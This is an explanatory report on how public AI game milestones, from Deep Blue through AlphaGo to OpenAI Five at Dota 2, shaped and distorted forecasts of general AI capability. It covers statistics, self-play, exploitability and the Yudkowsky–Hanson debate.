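# How public game milestones distort forecasts of general AI capability

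## Game milestones, forecasts and the terms needed to compare them

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have tested their programs on board games since around 1950, when the mathematician Claude Shannon proposed how a computer might choose chess moves (Peterson, 1997, *Silicon Champions of the Game*). Games make good tests because they have exact rules, a clear result and human champions to measure against. A *game milestone* is a publicised first success of an AI system at a game, usually against top humans or on a test made up of games. After such a success, people often revise their *timeline*, their forecast of when AI will reach some stated level of general capability. They also tend to revise how much they think people can rely on AI systems, which is a separate matter.

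### Deep Blue, 1997

In May 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3½–2½ over six games in New York. Kasparov had beaten an earlier version 4–2 the year before, and most experts expected him to win again. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) admitted that after the 1996 match he had told his AI students it would be many years before computers could challenge the best humans.

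*Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997) goes through the match game by game. Kasparov won the first. In the second he steered for a closed position, where pawns lock in the pieces and there is little to calculate, because computers were thought to play such positions badly. Deep Blue slowly squeezed him until he resigned. Chess players on the internet soon found that he had resigned a drawn position. The drawing line was slightly deeper than Deep Blue had searched, and Kasparov had missed it too. The next three games were draws. In the sixth, Kasparov apparently played two opening moves in the wrong order and lost within 19 moves.

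Deep Blue showed that a computer could play chess at championship level, including in positions where calculation was not supposed to be enough. It is less clear whether it was better than Kasparov. Schaeffer and Plaat thought that Kasparov had played the better chess but wasted his chances, and that Deep Blue had yet to show it could beat the other top grandmasters. A six-game match is also weak evidence of which player is better. If two equal players each have a 25% chance of winning any game and a 50% chance of drawing it, each has a 39% chance of winning the match. Kasparov asked for ten more games, but IBM did not take up the offer.

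Conclusions about machine intelligence varied widely. *Newsweek* had billed the match as "The Brain's Last Stand". The columnist Charles Krauthammer, in the Washington Examiner's *Be Afraid* (1997), wrote that the second game amounted to passing the Turing test, in which a machine counts as intelligent if observers cannot tell it from a human. Despite the alarming title, he limited this claim to chess and added that general intelligence might take decades more and self-awareness might take centuries.

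Specialists disagreed about which ingredient mattered most in computer chess. *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997) presents two views. Yasser Seirawan, a grandmaster who had commentated on the match, called computers "really quite dumb" and no match for the brain. Herbert Simon and Toshinori Munakata, both computer scientists, were more hopeful. They noted that IBM had only doubled the machine's speed since 1996, which added less than one move of lookahead, and they credited most of the improvement to better chess knowledge. If so, combining knowledge with other AI methods might help with weather forecasting, medical diagnosis and finance. Hans Berliner of Carnegie Mellon University drew a different lesson from computer chess, telling Peterson that "brute force is a practical way of doing things".

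McDermott thought Deep Blue was too narrow to count as fully intelligent, since it could not recognise or pick up a chess piece. But he rejected the popular argument that "blind" search can't be intelligence. He pointed out that any real explanation of intelligence will have to build it from small operations that are not themselves intelligent, including those of neurons.

### Four claims that people rest on one result

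Much of this disagreement was not about the chess at all, because the writers were answering different questions. People use a single win to support at least four claims:

- The system plays this game well.
- The method behind it works on other problems.
- General AI is nearer than people had thought.
- The system is dependable, so it will not fail badly when opponents or conditions change.

Each of these needs its own evidence. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives a strict way to see why, writing an inference from a test score as M ∧ A → I, where M is the measurement, A the assumptions that someone has to add and I the conclusion. The scheme is meant for scores on fixed datasets, but it carries over to matches fairly well. Even the modest conclusion that a system would do about as well on more of the same requires a test that is independent of the system,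 randomly sampled and large enough. Six games against one opponent, Kasparov, meet these conditions poorly. IBM had prepared openings specifically for him, although *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) reports that none of that preparation came up in the games.

Deep Blue played full chess under tournament rules. Many later milestones have been *restricted demonstrations*, which are matches or tests whose rules, inputs or opponents are narrower than the task named in the headline. In those cases, even the claim about the game needs to be narrowed.

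Wider conclusions need more assumptions, and one bad assumption can invalidate them. The original score can still show which system is better, even if it poorly predicts how well either will do in a new setting. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss ImageNet, a famous test of image recognition. When researchers rebuilt it with new pictures, the models did about 11% to 14% worse, but their order stayed the same. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, adds that the problem may lie in how findings are combined. In a legal-research example, a benchmark result and a study of the tool in use can both be sound but fail to connect, so neither supports the conclusion people draw from the two together.

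John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, doubted at the time that Deep Blue's method would work elsewhere. In *AI as Sport*, McCarthy (1997) cited an old remark that chess is the fruit fly of AI and complained that the field had started breeding racing fruit flies. He argued that if a chessboard were stretched to 8 by 32 squares, humans would play almost as well as before, because they divide a position into regions and think about each one. Programs like Deep Blue treated the board as a whole and would no longer be able to search deeply. He believed they would fail for the same reason at Go, which has up to 361 possible moves in a position. He was right about Deep Blue's method, but the program that beat a Go champion in 2016 used a different one, and nobody had to program it by hand to divide the board into regions.

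François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) explains why people expected work on chess to lead to more general machine abilities. In the 1970s the psychologist and AI pioneer Allen Newell wrote that chess requires people to use planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning, and it was natural to assume that a machine would need these too. But while people play chess by applying general abilities to it, a machine can play by a shortcut that involves none of them. According to Chollet, researchers ended up with a way to build chess programs, which carried over only to similar board games. Canaan and colleagues describe the same mistake as inferring competence from performance. A person who is the best in the world at Go can surely manage on a board of another size, but the same can't be assumed of a program.

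The inference from a game to general AI is known as the "first-step fallacy". Melanie Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) borrows this term from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus for the belief that any improvement, however small, is progress along a line that ends in general AI. Dreyfus's brother Stuart compared this to crediting the first monkey up a tree with progress towards the moon. Nothing about climbing trees carries over to rockets, but some early improvements do lead to the larger goal, so applying the label doesn't settle any particular case. Whether a game program is progress towards general AI depends on how much of its method carries over, and judging that takes evidence from outside the game.

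### Tree search, visits and self-play

Most of the programs in this report choose their moves by looking ahead, a method called *tree search*. The program lists its legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, and its own answers to those, so the possibilities branch like a tree. It scores the positions at the ends of the branches and works backwards, assuming each side will pick whatever is best for itself.

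The number of possible positions grows very quickly with each move. If every chess position offers about 40 moves, there are 1,600 positions after two moves (one by each side), 2.56 million after four and about 4 billion after six. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, so it could have examined all 4 billion in about 20 seconds. It could search much deeper than that because it skipped branches that could not affect its choice, and Simon and Munakata put the effective number of moves per position at only four or five. In Go, four moves from an empty board give about 17 billion positions.

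Modern Go programs therefore examine far fewer positions and choose them more carefully. KataGo, a leading public Go program, uses a neural network, a large mathematical function that training adjusts to fit examples. For each position it is given, the network estimates the probability of each possible next move and who will win. The search follows the promising branches, adds a position to the tree, updates its estimates and starts again from the top. The number of *visits* is how many positions the program examines this way before it plays a move.

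More visits generally mean stronger play. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that, without search, the strongest KataGo network of the time was comparable to a top-100 European player, and that with 4,096 visits it was much stronger than the best humans. *Superhuman* here means stronger than the best humans in ordinary play, so a superhuman system may still be beatable.

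The network gets its skill from *self-play*, training in which a system learns from games against copies of itself. After each batch of games, training shifts the network's move probabilities towards the moves that the search preferred, and its estimates of the winner towards the actual results. A better network improves the search, which produces better games to learn from. This loop can continue for as long as computing power is available.

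TD-Gammon, a backgammon program by Gerald Tesauro at IBM, learned by self-play in the early 1990s, before Deep Blue's victory. It came within one point of a former world champion over 40 games, and human players changed some of their standard opening moves because of it. An early worry was that a program trained this way would not cope with unconventional opponents. Tesauro told Peterson that it did very well against all kinds of strategies. Peterson's article gives the dice as the likely reason, since random rolls during training seem to force the program into all sorts of positions, but chess and Go have no dice. Even in backgammon, Brian Sheppard, who was writing his own program, saw that some situations never come up when a program plays only itself, and that a human expert can bring them about fairly regularly.

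### Average case, worst case and exploitability

Sheppard worries about the difference between *average-case performance*, how well a system does against its usual opponents, and *worst-case performance*, how well it does against its most damaging opponent. Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to show the difference in full. In this example, a win scores 1 point, a loss −1 and a tie 0, and one player chooses rock 50% of the time and paper and scissors 25% each.

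Against an opponent who chooses at random, with equal chances, this player breaks even. So does every other player, which means that any number of games against random opponents would fail to reveal the fondness for rock. Against someone who always plays scissors, the rock-lover gains 0.25 points a game and looks rather good. But against someone who always plays paper, rock loses half the time, scissors wins a quarter of the time and paper ties:

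0.5 × (−1) + 0.25 × (+1) + 0.25 × 0 = −0.25 points a game.

*Exploitability* measures this weakness as the amount the best possible opponent gains against a fixed strategy, beyond the value of the game under perfect play. Rock-paper-scissors has a value of zero, and the best reply to the rock-lover is to always play paper, which gains 0.25 on average, so the rock-lover's exploitability is 0.25. A player who mixes all three moves equally has an exploitability of zero but only breaks even on average against any opponent, so the rock-lover would rank higher in a field full of scissors players.

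Nobody can calculate exploitability exactly for Go, which has around 10^172 possible positions, so researchers look for a damaging opponent instead. If they find one, its winnings set a minimum for the exploitability, because the best possible opponent would win at least as much. If they find none, the weakness may not exist, or they may not have searched well enough.

Always playing paper in rock-paper-scissors doesn't show general skill, since it loses to anyone who always plays scissors. This is an example of *non-transitivity*, where A beats B and B beats C, yet C beats A. Non-transitivity is a problem for self-play because a learner that trains only against its latest self can go from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock forever, beating its previous version every time. Some idealised forms of self-play provably end in an unexploitable strategy, and some researchers have argued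 that in real games like Go the cycles shrink as players get stronger. This made it reasonable to hope that a superhuman Go program would have few weaknesses, but that hope weakened when Wang and colleagues trained an opponent that beat KataGo and lost to amateurs.

### Updating on a milestone

A forecaster can learn from a milestone by using the standard rule for revising beliefs: posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio. The prior odds are how strongly the forecaster favoured a hypothesis over its rival before the result. The *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable the result is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. If the ratio is near 1, the odds barely change, however surprising the result.

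The ratio has to be worked out separately for each claim. Deep Blue's win was strong evidence against McDermott's view that computers were many years away from challenging the best players. It was much weaker evidence about when general AI would arrive. Seirawan thought that machines, which kept getting faster, were bound to beat the human champion, whether in 1997 or 2007. If he was right, the win was about as likely if general AI was twenty years away as if it was a century away, so it should hardly have changed forecasts of when general AI would arrive.

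## AlphaGo's 2016 victory and the conclusions drawn from it

For almost twenty years after Deep Blue, Go was the standard example of a game that computers could not play well. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and the one who controls more of the board at the end wins. A typical position has about 250 legal moves, and counting pieces doesn't give a rough measure of who is ahead, as it does in chess. The best programs played like strong amateurs. Then AlphaGo, from the Google-owned London laboratory DeepMind, beat a professional in October 2015 and one of the world's best players five months later.

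### The matches with Fan Hui and Lee Sedol

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) reported that AlphaGo won all five formal games against Fan Hui, a professional player and the European champion. They also played five informal games with much less thinking time, and Fan won two of those. The 5–0 score was fair, because Fan had chosen the conditions and both sides had agreed that only the formal games would decide the match. But the full record of 8–2 is a better guide to the gap between them, and DeepMind used all ten games to estimate Fan's strength relative to the programs.

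European champions are not among the world's best Go players. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, said he could not yet tell whether AlphaGo's win over the European champion, Fan Hui, was as big as Kasparov's defeat, because Lee Sedol of South Korea was considerably stronger than Fan (Conn, *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?*, 2016). Lee had won 18 world titles. Before his own match against AlphaGo, he expected to win 5–0 or perhaps 4–1, according to NPR's *After three losses master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016).

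AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in Seoul between 9 and 15 March 2016. *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016), by DeepMind's chief executive, records the games. Each player had two hours plus three one-minute overtime periods, and neither had a handicap. Lee lost the first three games, won the fourth and lost the fifth after 280 moves.

AlphaGo played the full game under normal conditions in Seoul, but the program was partly specialized for those conditions. White gets points as compensation for moving second, and DeepMind had trained part of AlphaGo specifically for the 7.5 points used in the match. A human professional can adjust to a different figure with little trouble.

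Five games is also a small sample. If AlphaGo and Lee had been equally strong, AlphaGo would still have won at least four of the five about 19% of the time (6 in 32). An updated version, AlphaGo Master, went undefeated in 60 games around the start of 2017, a run that Okun (2017) mentions in a report from China, *New version of AlphaGo self-trained and much more efficient*. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the world number one, 3–0. After that, nobody could seriously dispute that AlphaGo was superhuman at ordinary Go.

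### How AlphaGo chose its moves

IBM's engineers had written Deep Blue's rules for judging a position by hand. AlphaGo learned to judge positions from examples, in stages.

DeepMind started with a *policy network*, which takes a position and gives a probability for each possible move. The team trained it to predict the human's next move in about 30 million positions from games between strong players on an online server. It was right 57% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier attempt. The team then improved a copy of the network by self-play, choosing its opponents at random from its earlier versions so that it would not adapt too closely to the latest one. The improved copy won more than 80% of its games against the original.

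A separate *value network* estimates who will win. The team first trained it on human games, but successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same result, so the network memorised the games without learning to evaluate positions. Its error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. The team then trained it on one position from each of 30 million self-play games, which brought the two errors to 0.226 and 0.234.

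During a match, a tree search brings the networks together. At each position in the tree, the program follows the move with the highest value of

Q + u, where u is proportional to P / (1 + N).

Q is the average result the search has found for a move so far, P is the probability the policy network gives it, and N is the number of times the search has visited it. Suppose one move has a probability of 30% and five visits, and another has a probability of 10% and none. P / (1 + N) is 0.05 for the first and 0.10 for the second, so the search will try the second move next unless the first has been giving clearly better results.

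AlphaGo evaluated each new position its search reached by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of a *rollout*, a very fast, crude game that the program played from there to the end. When the search ended, it played the move it had visited most often. Silver and colleagues note that AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions against Fan than Deep Blue had against Kasparov.

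AlphaGo's combination of neural networks, search and rollouts mattered more than any one part. On the Elo scale, where a lead of 230 points means winning about 79% of games, AlphaGo on a single machine scored 2,890. Without rollouts it scored 2,177, and without the value network 2,416. The policy network on its own, with no search, scored 1,517, below the 1,929 scored by Crazy Stone, the best earlier program in the test.

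The 2016 version of AlphaGo learned partly by imitating human players and partly by playing itself, though many news stories said it taught itself Go by playing millions of games. Its search worked better with the policy network that imitated humans than with the stronger copy trained by self-play, presumably because humans consider a wider range of good moves.

AlphaGo Zero, announced in October 2017, did teach itself. It began with random moves, learned without human games, and used one network instead of two, with no rollouts (Silver and Hassabis, 2017, *AlphaGo Zero*). After three days of training, it beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to 0. It played on only four of Google's AI chips, but training it took far more computing.

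### Game 4 and the "knowledge gap"

In the game it lost, AlphaGo was ahead until move 78, when Lee wedged a white stone between two black ones. AlphaGo answered with a mistake and never recovered. Admirers called Lee's move "God's Touch", and Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* puts the odds of anyone playing it at 1 in 10,000.

Michael Redmond, a top-ranked professional who had commentated on the match, went over the game and became convinced that Lee Sedol's move 78 did not work, as Garlock (2016) reported the next day in *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa*. If so, AlphaGo missed a good answer. The DeepMind team looked for a software bug and found none. Ioannis Antonoglou, a member of the team, told IT Brew (*Where does AlphaGo go now*, 2025) that the only bug was Lee's ingenuity. But if Redmond was right, the fault lay in what AlphaGo had learned, even though the code was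 working as intended.

In a talk that June, DeepMind's Aja Huang suggested two possible causes of AlphaGo's error, according to the Go forum thread *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed* (wineandgolover, 2016). The right answer may have been too deep in the search tree, or the training data may have had too few similar positions for the value network to judge this one properly. Huang said the latest version answered correctly. A listener asked how many more holes like this AlphaGo had. Its programmers were poorly equipped to find out because, as they had told NPR during the match, they were not good enough at Go to test its weaknesses.

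By May 2017 Hassabis was calling the problem a "knowledge gap". In The Verge's *AI, the humanity!*, he said DeepMind could not patch it like an ordinary bug and had to get the system to explore that part of the game. The team could use opponents designed to push AlphaGo into unfamiliar positions, and keep a variety of AlphaGo versions to play each other. They also wrote a program that searched old self-play games for similar problems, which gave them a library of positions for testing new versions. Hassabis expected all kinds of learning systems to have such gaps.

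David Silver, who led the research, later gave a more hopeful account in Communications of the ACM's *Playing With, and Against, Computers*. He called the errors "delusions". The team had collected 100 positions that caused them. AlphaZero, a successor that also learned chess and the Japanese game shogi, got all 100 right without special training. Silver concluded that self-play would correct its own mistakes if researchers trusted it.

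DeepMind already knew about all 100 positions in the test, so the test could not show how many unknown gaps were left. AlphaGo's three wins against Ke Jie could not show this either, although The Verge took them as a sign that the gaps had closed. Self-play corrects an error only when some opponent in training exploits it. KataGo, which also learned by self-play, turned out to have gaps of this kind, so Hassabis's warning has proved more accurate than Silver's optimism.

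### Did the win come a decade early?

AlphaGo affected people's timelines in large part because it was said to have arrived ten years ahead of schedule. Silver and colleagues wrote that people had believed a win over a professional was at least a decade away, and cited three works, two of which date from 2000 and 2002. A prediction made in 2002 that the win was at least ten years away would have been correct.

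The third was a 2014 *Wired* article in which Rémi Coulom, the creator of Crazy Stone, was asked when a machine would beat a professional without a handicap. Coulom said "maybe ten years" and added that he did not like to make predictions. That would have been about 2024, some eight years after AlphaGo's win. The article also noted that Feng-Hsiung Hsu, Deep Blue's chief engineer, had made much the same forecast in 2007, which turned out to be nearly right.

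Other people had expected the win sooner. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita, who wrote Go programs, extended the trend in their strength and predicted they would pass the best humans in four years, which was one year off. In early 2015 Michael Bowling, whose group had essentially solved a form of two-player poker, predicted it would take five years at most.

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, collected these forecasts in an essay between the two matches. He knew of no careful survey of experts about Go, so he thought the "decade" came from a selective reading of casual remarks. He also answered the objection that Yamashita's forecast proves little because it may have been a lucky extrapolation. Progress had slowed after 2011, and a forecaster who updated the trend in early 2015 would probably have chosen a later date. But progress had picked up again before DeepMind's announcement, as a small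 team at Facebook and the makers of Zen added neural networks to their programs. Brundage concluded that AlphaGo was perhaps a few years ahead of the trend.

The trend is uncertain. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* repeats a warning from the programmer David Fotland that early ratings of Go programs are unreliable because the programs seldom played in human tournaments.

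Brundage's more important point was that the trend reflected the work of small teams with modest computers. AlphaGo had a team of 15 to 20 people, including experts in computer Go, and used far more hardware than any earlier Go program. A forecast that leaves out effort and money will look wrong when a rich company invests in the problem. Some game researchers had agreed a year or so earlier that a serious push by Google or a similar company could speed up progress in computer Go.

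DeepMind's own tests suggest that the large cluster was not the main reason AlphaGo beat other programs. On one machine with 48 processors and 8 graphics chips, AlphaGo was 961 Elo points above Crazy Stone. Spreading it over 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips added only 250 points. Even the single-machine comparison is uneven, however, because Crazy Stone had only 32 processors and no graphics chips. Brundage had also wondered how much AlphaGo depended on its collection of human games. A year and a half later, AlphaGo Zero played better without them.

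But he also observed that extra hardware alone took AlphaGo from about 2,200 points to over 3,000, roughly from amateur to professional level. If the whole range of human skill is that narrow, an AI system can cross it quickly, and people who watch only for the moment it passes the best humans will get little warning.

AlphaGo's 2016 victory did surprise researchers. Francesca Rossi, an AI scientist at IBM, told Conn that they had not expected it so soon. But the claim about how early it came became stronger as people repeated it. In March 2016 Hassabis wrote that the win came a decade earlier than "many predicted". Google DeepMind's page about AlphaGo now describes it as coming a decade before experts "thought possible". Coulom had guessed when a win would probably happen, but he never said it could not happen sooner.

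### What people thought it meant for general AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and had been warning about advanced AI for years, wrote on Facebook that the Fan Hui result, unlike Deep Blue, was a sign that little time remained. Chess-style calculation works badly in Go. Human masters rely heavily on intuition, and since nobody evolved to play Go, that intuition must come from a more general ability to learn. Now a neural network was doing the work of that intuition, and a single DeepMind design had already learned many different Atari games. Yudkowsky inferred that human intelligence might be less complicated than people thought, and that existing algorithms were starting to reach its foundations. He suggested that the next sign might be a similar jump in computer programming.

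He accepted that AlphaGo had come a decade early and treated this as a break from the trend in computer Go, but the experts' guesses had never measured that trend. Playing Go well is also a long way from learning as broadly as a human does. Brundage thought researchers were finding general ways to build narrow systems, and that this need not bring them much closer to building a general one.

AlphaGo Zero reopened an older argument between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson about "foom", their term for a single AI project suddenly improving so fast that it overtakes the rest of the world. Hanson doubted this could happen because he expected capable AI to need a great deal of accumulated knowledge and many specialised parts, which a whole economy of companies would supply.

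Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, argued that AlphaGo Zero counted against Hanson's view. The program was simpler than its predecessors and played better than they did without using centuries of human Go knowledge. One laboratory had built it without help from a large market. In two years, computers had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to far surpassing all of them, without any program redesigning itself. Yudkowsky acknowledged that AlphaGo was not a general AI and that Go is a closed system, ideal for self-play, but he thought even narrow progress should not look like this if Hanson were right.

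Hanson answered that they disagreed about breadth. Computer science already had simple tools that produced superhuman results, such as methods for sorting lists, and he saw AlphaGo Zero as another. In his experience, most real problems need complicated combinations of tools, so finding another good one was weak evidence of how close general AI was. He thought progress averaged over all areas had been slow enough that human-level AI might take centuries.

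Hanson's view allows for an occasional powerful tool, but Yudkowsky's makes such tools more likely, so AlphaGo Zero slightly favoured Yudkowsky's. A reader who joined the discussion proposed a better test, which was to see whether AI systems became more capable over many years without becoming more complicated.

Others thought the match had little to do with general AI. Littman (2016), in *Why a Machine Defeating a Human Does Not Signal the Apocalypse*, called it "a relatively narrow achievement". The Christian Science Monitor's editorial *What AlphaGo’s win could mean* described Go as a tiny part of human experience and general AI as still a long way off. The newspaper still expected AI to spread quickly, and thought routine office jobs were in more danger than those of plumbers and electricians.

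There were also signs of political interest in AI, at least in China. Hassabis and Fan (2017), in *Exploring the mysteries of Go with AlphaGo and China's top players*, announced the match with Ke Jie as part of a summit with the Chinese government and the national Go association. Covering the event, Fortune (2017) reported that AI had "shot up the agenda" since Lee's defeat. The timing is consistent with AlphaGo's victory having contributed, but AI was advancing in many areas that year, so it is hard to say how much of the interest was due to Go.

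### Where AlphaGo's methods went

*From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026), written for the tenth anniversary of AlphaGo's victory, connects much of DeepMind's later work to AlphaGo. Hassabis has a stake in this account because he heads the company that built AlphaGo and now sells the Gemini language models. The connection is strong in some cases and weak in others.

Rossi was right to think in 2016 that the techniques would be useful beyond Go. The evidence is clearest in other games. AlphaZero used the same method for Go, chess and shogi. MuZero learned how each of these games behaves without being given the rules, and it learned Atari games as well. Silver told Communications of the ACM that outside groups had used AlphaZero to plan chemical syntheses and to solve a problem in quantum computing.

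Mathematics is the next closest field to Go. Hassabis calls AlphaProof, which proves formal mathematical statements, the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's design. Together with another system, AlphaGeometry 2, it reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Like a board game, formal proof suits this method because the rules are exact, a computer can check whether an attempt has succeeded, and the system can practise as much as needed. But AlphaProof combines AlphaZero's learning and search with a language model, which did not come from AlphaGo.

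AlphaFold is DeepMind's most celebrated scientific result, but it is the weakest example of AlphaGo's methods carrying over to other problems. In 2017 Silver and Hassabis hoped that techniques similar to AlphaGo Zero's might help predict how proteins fold. AlphaFold 2 solved the problem in 2020, and Hassabis shared a Nobel Prize for it. But in his retrospective he names no AlphaGo technique that AlphaFold 2 uses. AlphaFold 2 learned mainly from protein structures that laboratories had already determined. It does not play against itself or search a tree of moves. Both systems use deep neural networks, but so does most modern AI. The success with Go seems to have given DeepMind the confidence to try protein folding, but that is poor evidence that the method carried over.

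Hassabis is vaguer about language models. He says that an advanced version of Gemini reached gold-medal level at the 2025 Olympiad with an approach "inspired by AlphaGo", and that the latest Gemini models use some techniques from AlphaGo and AlphaZero, but he does not say which. Companies do train *reasoning models*, language models that work through a problem in writing before they answer, in a similar way to AlphaGo. The training rewards correct answers, much as AlphaGo's rewarded wins, and it works best in subjects like mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer.

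But this training only helps a model that already gets the answer right sometimes. That ability comes from learning to predict the next word in enormous amounts of human writing. Researchers found that a network trained this way could translate, answer questions and write code without being built separately for each task. This brought AI much closer to general ability than any Go program did, and the match in Seoul gave no evidence that it would happen.

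Reasoning models are trained more like the 2016 AlphaGo, which first imitated people and then improved by trial and error. AlphaGo Zero, if anything, seemed to suggest the opposite approach, that AI could soon do without learning from humans. A Go program can skip imitation because the rules of Go determine who has won, but most uses of language have no such rule.

Language models give each side of the foom debate some support. They do fairly well on the test that Hanson's reader proposed, since a few simple designs now cover a very wide range of tasks. Hanson's estimate of "centuries" looks far too long. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of their predictions, also sides with Yudkowsky on Cyc, a hand-built store of common-sense knowledge. He had dismissed it, and language models turned out not to need it. The jump in programming ability that he was watching for also came, but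 from systems that absorb human knowledge on a huge scale. Several companies also reached similar abilities within months of each other. Both facts are closer to what Hanson expected.

In a later published dialogue with Ngo, Yudkowsky said that events like AlphaZero had changed his views a lot. He was right to expect faster progress than Hanson did, but AlphaGo was weaker support for that than he thought, because most of the progress came from a different line of research. The sceptics also read too much into AlphaGo, in the opposite direction. They were right that it could only play Go, but they could not judge from one program's limits how far away general AI was. In June 2017, four months before DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, researchers at Google published the transformer, a network design they had developed for translation and the one behind today's language models.

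## OpenAI Five and the restricted game of Dota 2

In August 2017, a self-play program from OpenAI, then a non-profit AI laboratory, beat a former world champion at the video game Dota 2. Over the next twenty months, OpenAI moved on to the team game and beat the reigning world champions. AlphaGo had played the full game of Go, but OpenAI's team matches all used restricted versions of Dota 2, and the restrictions changed from one event to the next.

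Each Dota 2 team has five players, and each player controls one *hero*, chosen from about 115 with different abilities. The teams' bases are in opposite corners of a square map, and a team wins by destroying the Ancient, the main building in the other team's base. Weak computer-controlled soldiers called *creeps* march towards each base along three paths, or *lanes*, which towers defend. Players kill creeps for gold and spend it on items, which a *courier* carries out to them. Players can see only the parts of the map near their own team's units and buildings.

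A game lasts about 45 minutes. OpenAI's main paper on the project, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019), reports that the program chose an action about 20,000 times per game, compared with about 150 moves in a game of Go. Before play starts, the teams take turns choosing heroes. This *draft* matters a great deal because some heroes work well together and some are strong against particular opponents.

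### The one-on-one bot

OpenAI began with one-on-one Dota, a side format in which a player wins by killing the opponent's hero twice or destroying a tower. On 11 August 2017 its bot beat Danil "Dendi" Ishutin 2–0 on stage at The International, the annual world championship. OpenAI said in *Dota 2* (2017), its announcement of the win, that the bot had been undefeated that week against many top professionals and had learned to "improvise in response to unfamiliar situations".

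OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) gave a fuller record five days later. The professional player Pajkatt had won a game against the bot that Monday by buying a healing item, the magic wand, unusually early. Sumail Hassan, the top one-on-one player, lost 6–0 to the newest version and called it unbeatable, but he won two of three games against the previous day's version.

Visitors to the tournament also beat the bot. Valve, the game's publisher, offered 50 prizes for doing so, and htxt.co.za reported that players had claimed all 50 before the night was over. The winners were not professionals, according to Dot Esports. Visitors played more than 1,000 games and found three kinds of attack that worked. Some lured dozens of creeps at a time into chasing them around the map until the bot's tower wore down. Others bought a pair of items that made them faster than the bot and used the speed to get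 an early kill. Landing several spells in quick succession at the start also worked, but took a lot of skill.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, had said that the bot's strategies were "robust enough" to beat the top professionals (PC Gamer's *Elon Musk heralds the future of AI*). They were, but the bot could also lose to amateurs whom those professionals would presumably have beaten easily. OpenAI had dealt with Pajkatt's trick by adding early wands to the training, and thought it could deal with the visitors' tricks in a similar way, but this only works for tricks that somebody has already found.

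### From amateur teams to the world champions

The team version, OpenAI Five, used five copies of one neural network, each controlling a hero. By June 2018 it was beating amateur teams in games where both sides had to use the same five heroes.

On 5 August, at the Benchmark event, Five played a team of very strong players, four of whom had been professionals. It drafted its own heroes for the first two games and won both. The audience deliberately gave it a bad line-up for the third, which it lost. Four days later it lost 2–1 in private to Team Secret, a top professional team. At The International later that month it lost to paiN Gaming, one of the world's top 18 teams, and then to a group of Chinese stars. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) describes both games as close for the first 20 to 35 minutes.

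OpenAI kept training the same system until it had used about eight times as much computing. Berner and colleagues list twelve games against professional teams from October 2018 onward, and Five won them all. The last two were against OG, the reigning world champions, on 13 April 2019. A team evenly matched with its opponents would have had a 1 in 4,096 chance of winning all twelve. The machine-learning researcher Alex Irpan (2019) pointed out that OG had slipped to about 11th in one world ranking by then, but he didn't think this mattered much, because more training would probably have been enough to beat the higher-ranked teams too.

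The table combines the rules given in OpenAI's posts and paper with those reported by The Register (2018).

| | One-on-one, August 2017 | Benchmark, 5 August 2018 | The International, 22–23 August 2018 | OG, 13 April 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result for the AI | Won 2–0 | Won 2–1 | Lost both games | Won 2–0 |
| Heroes allowed | 1, the same for both sides | 18 | 18 | 17 |
| Couriers | Normal rules | Five per team, invulnerable | One per team, killable | One per team, killable |
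| Banned items | None | Several, including Bottle and Divine Rapier | Some, but Bottle allowed | Those that create or control extra units |
| Summons and illusions | No special ban | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Who chose the line-ups | Fixed in advance | Both teams drafted; the audience chose the AI's heroes in game 3 | A third party | Both teams drafted |
| AI's inputs | Data from the game | Data from the game | Data from the game | Data from the game |
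| AI's average reaction time | 67 ms | 200 ms | 200 ms | 217 ms |

### Which restrictions affected the results

The extra couriers clearly helped Five at the Benchmark. They kept bringing healing items, so its heroes could go on attacking when they would normally have had to retreat. OpenAI switched to a single courier only a few days before Five's first game at The International, but did not think this caused the two defeats. The earlier loss to Team Secret supports that view, because Five still had its extra couriers then. Five was probably not good enough yet to beat top teams.

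Line-ups mattered more. OpenAI (2018) reported that at the Benchmark, Five's network estimated its chance of winning at 95% after the first draft and at 2.9% with the heroes the audience chose. Five's drafting program relied on the small hero pool because it used the network's estimate for every possible pair of line-ups. There are about 11 million pairs with 18 heroes and about 4.9 million with 17. All 117 heroes that Berner and colleagues count would give about 22 quadrillion, far too many to check. In the first game against OG, Five's estimate of its own chances rose from 52.8% to 65.1% after OG's first pick alone. Drafting can't explain all of Five's success, however, because between October and January it beat professional teams five times with line-ups that were set in advance or identical for both sides.

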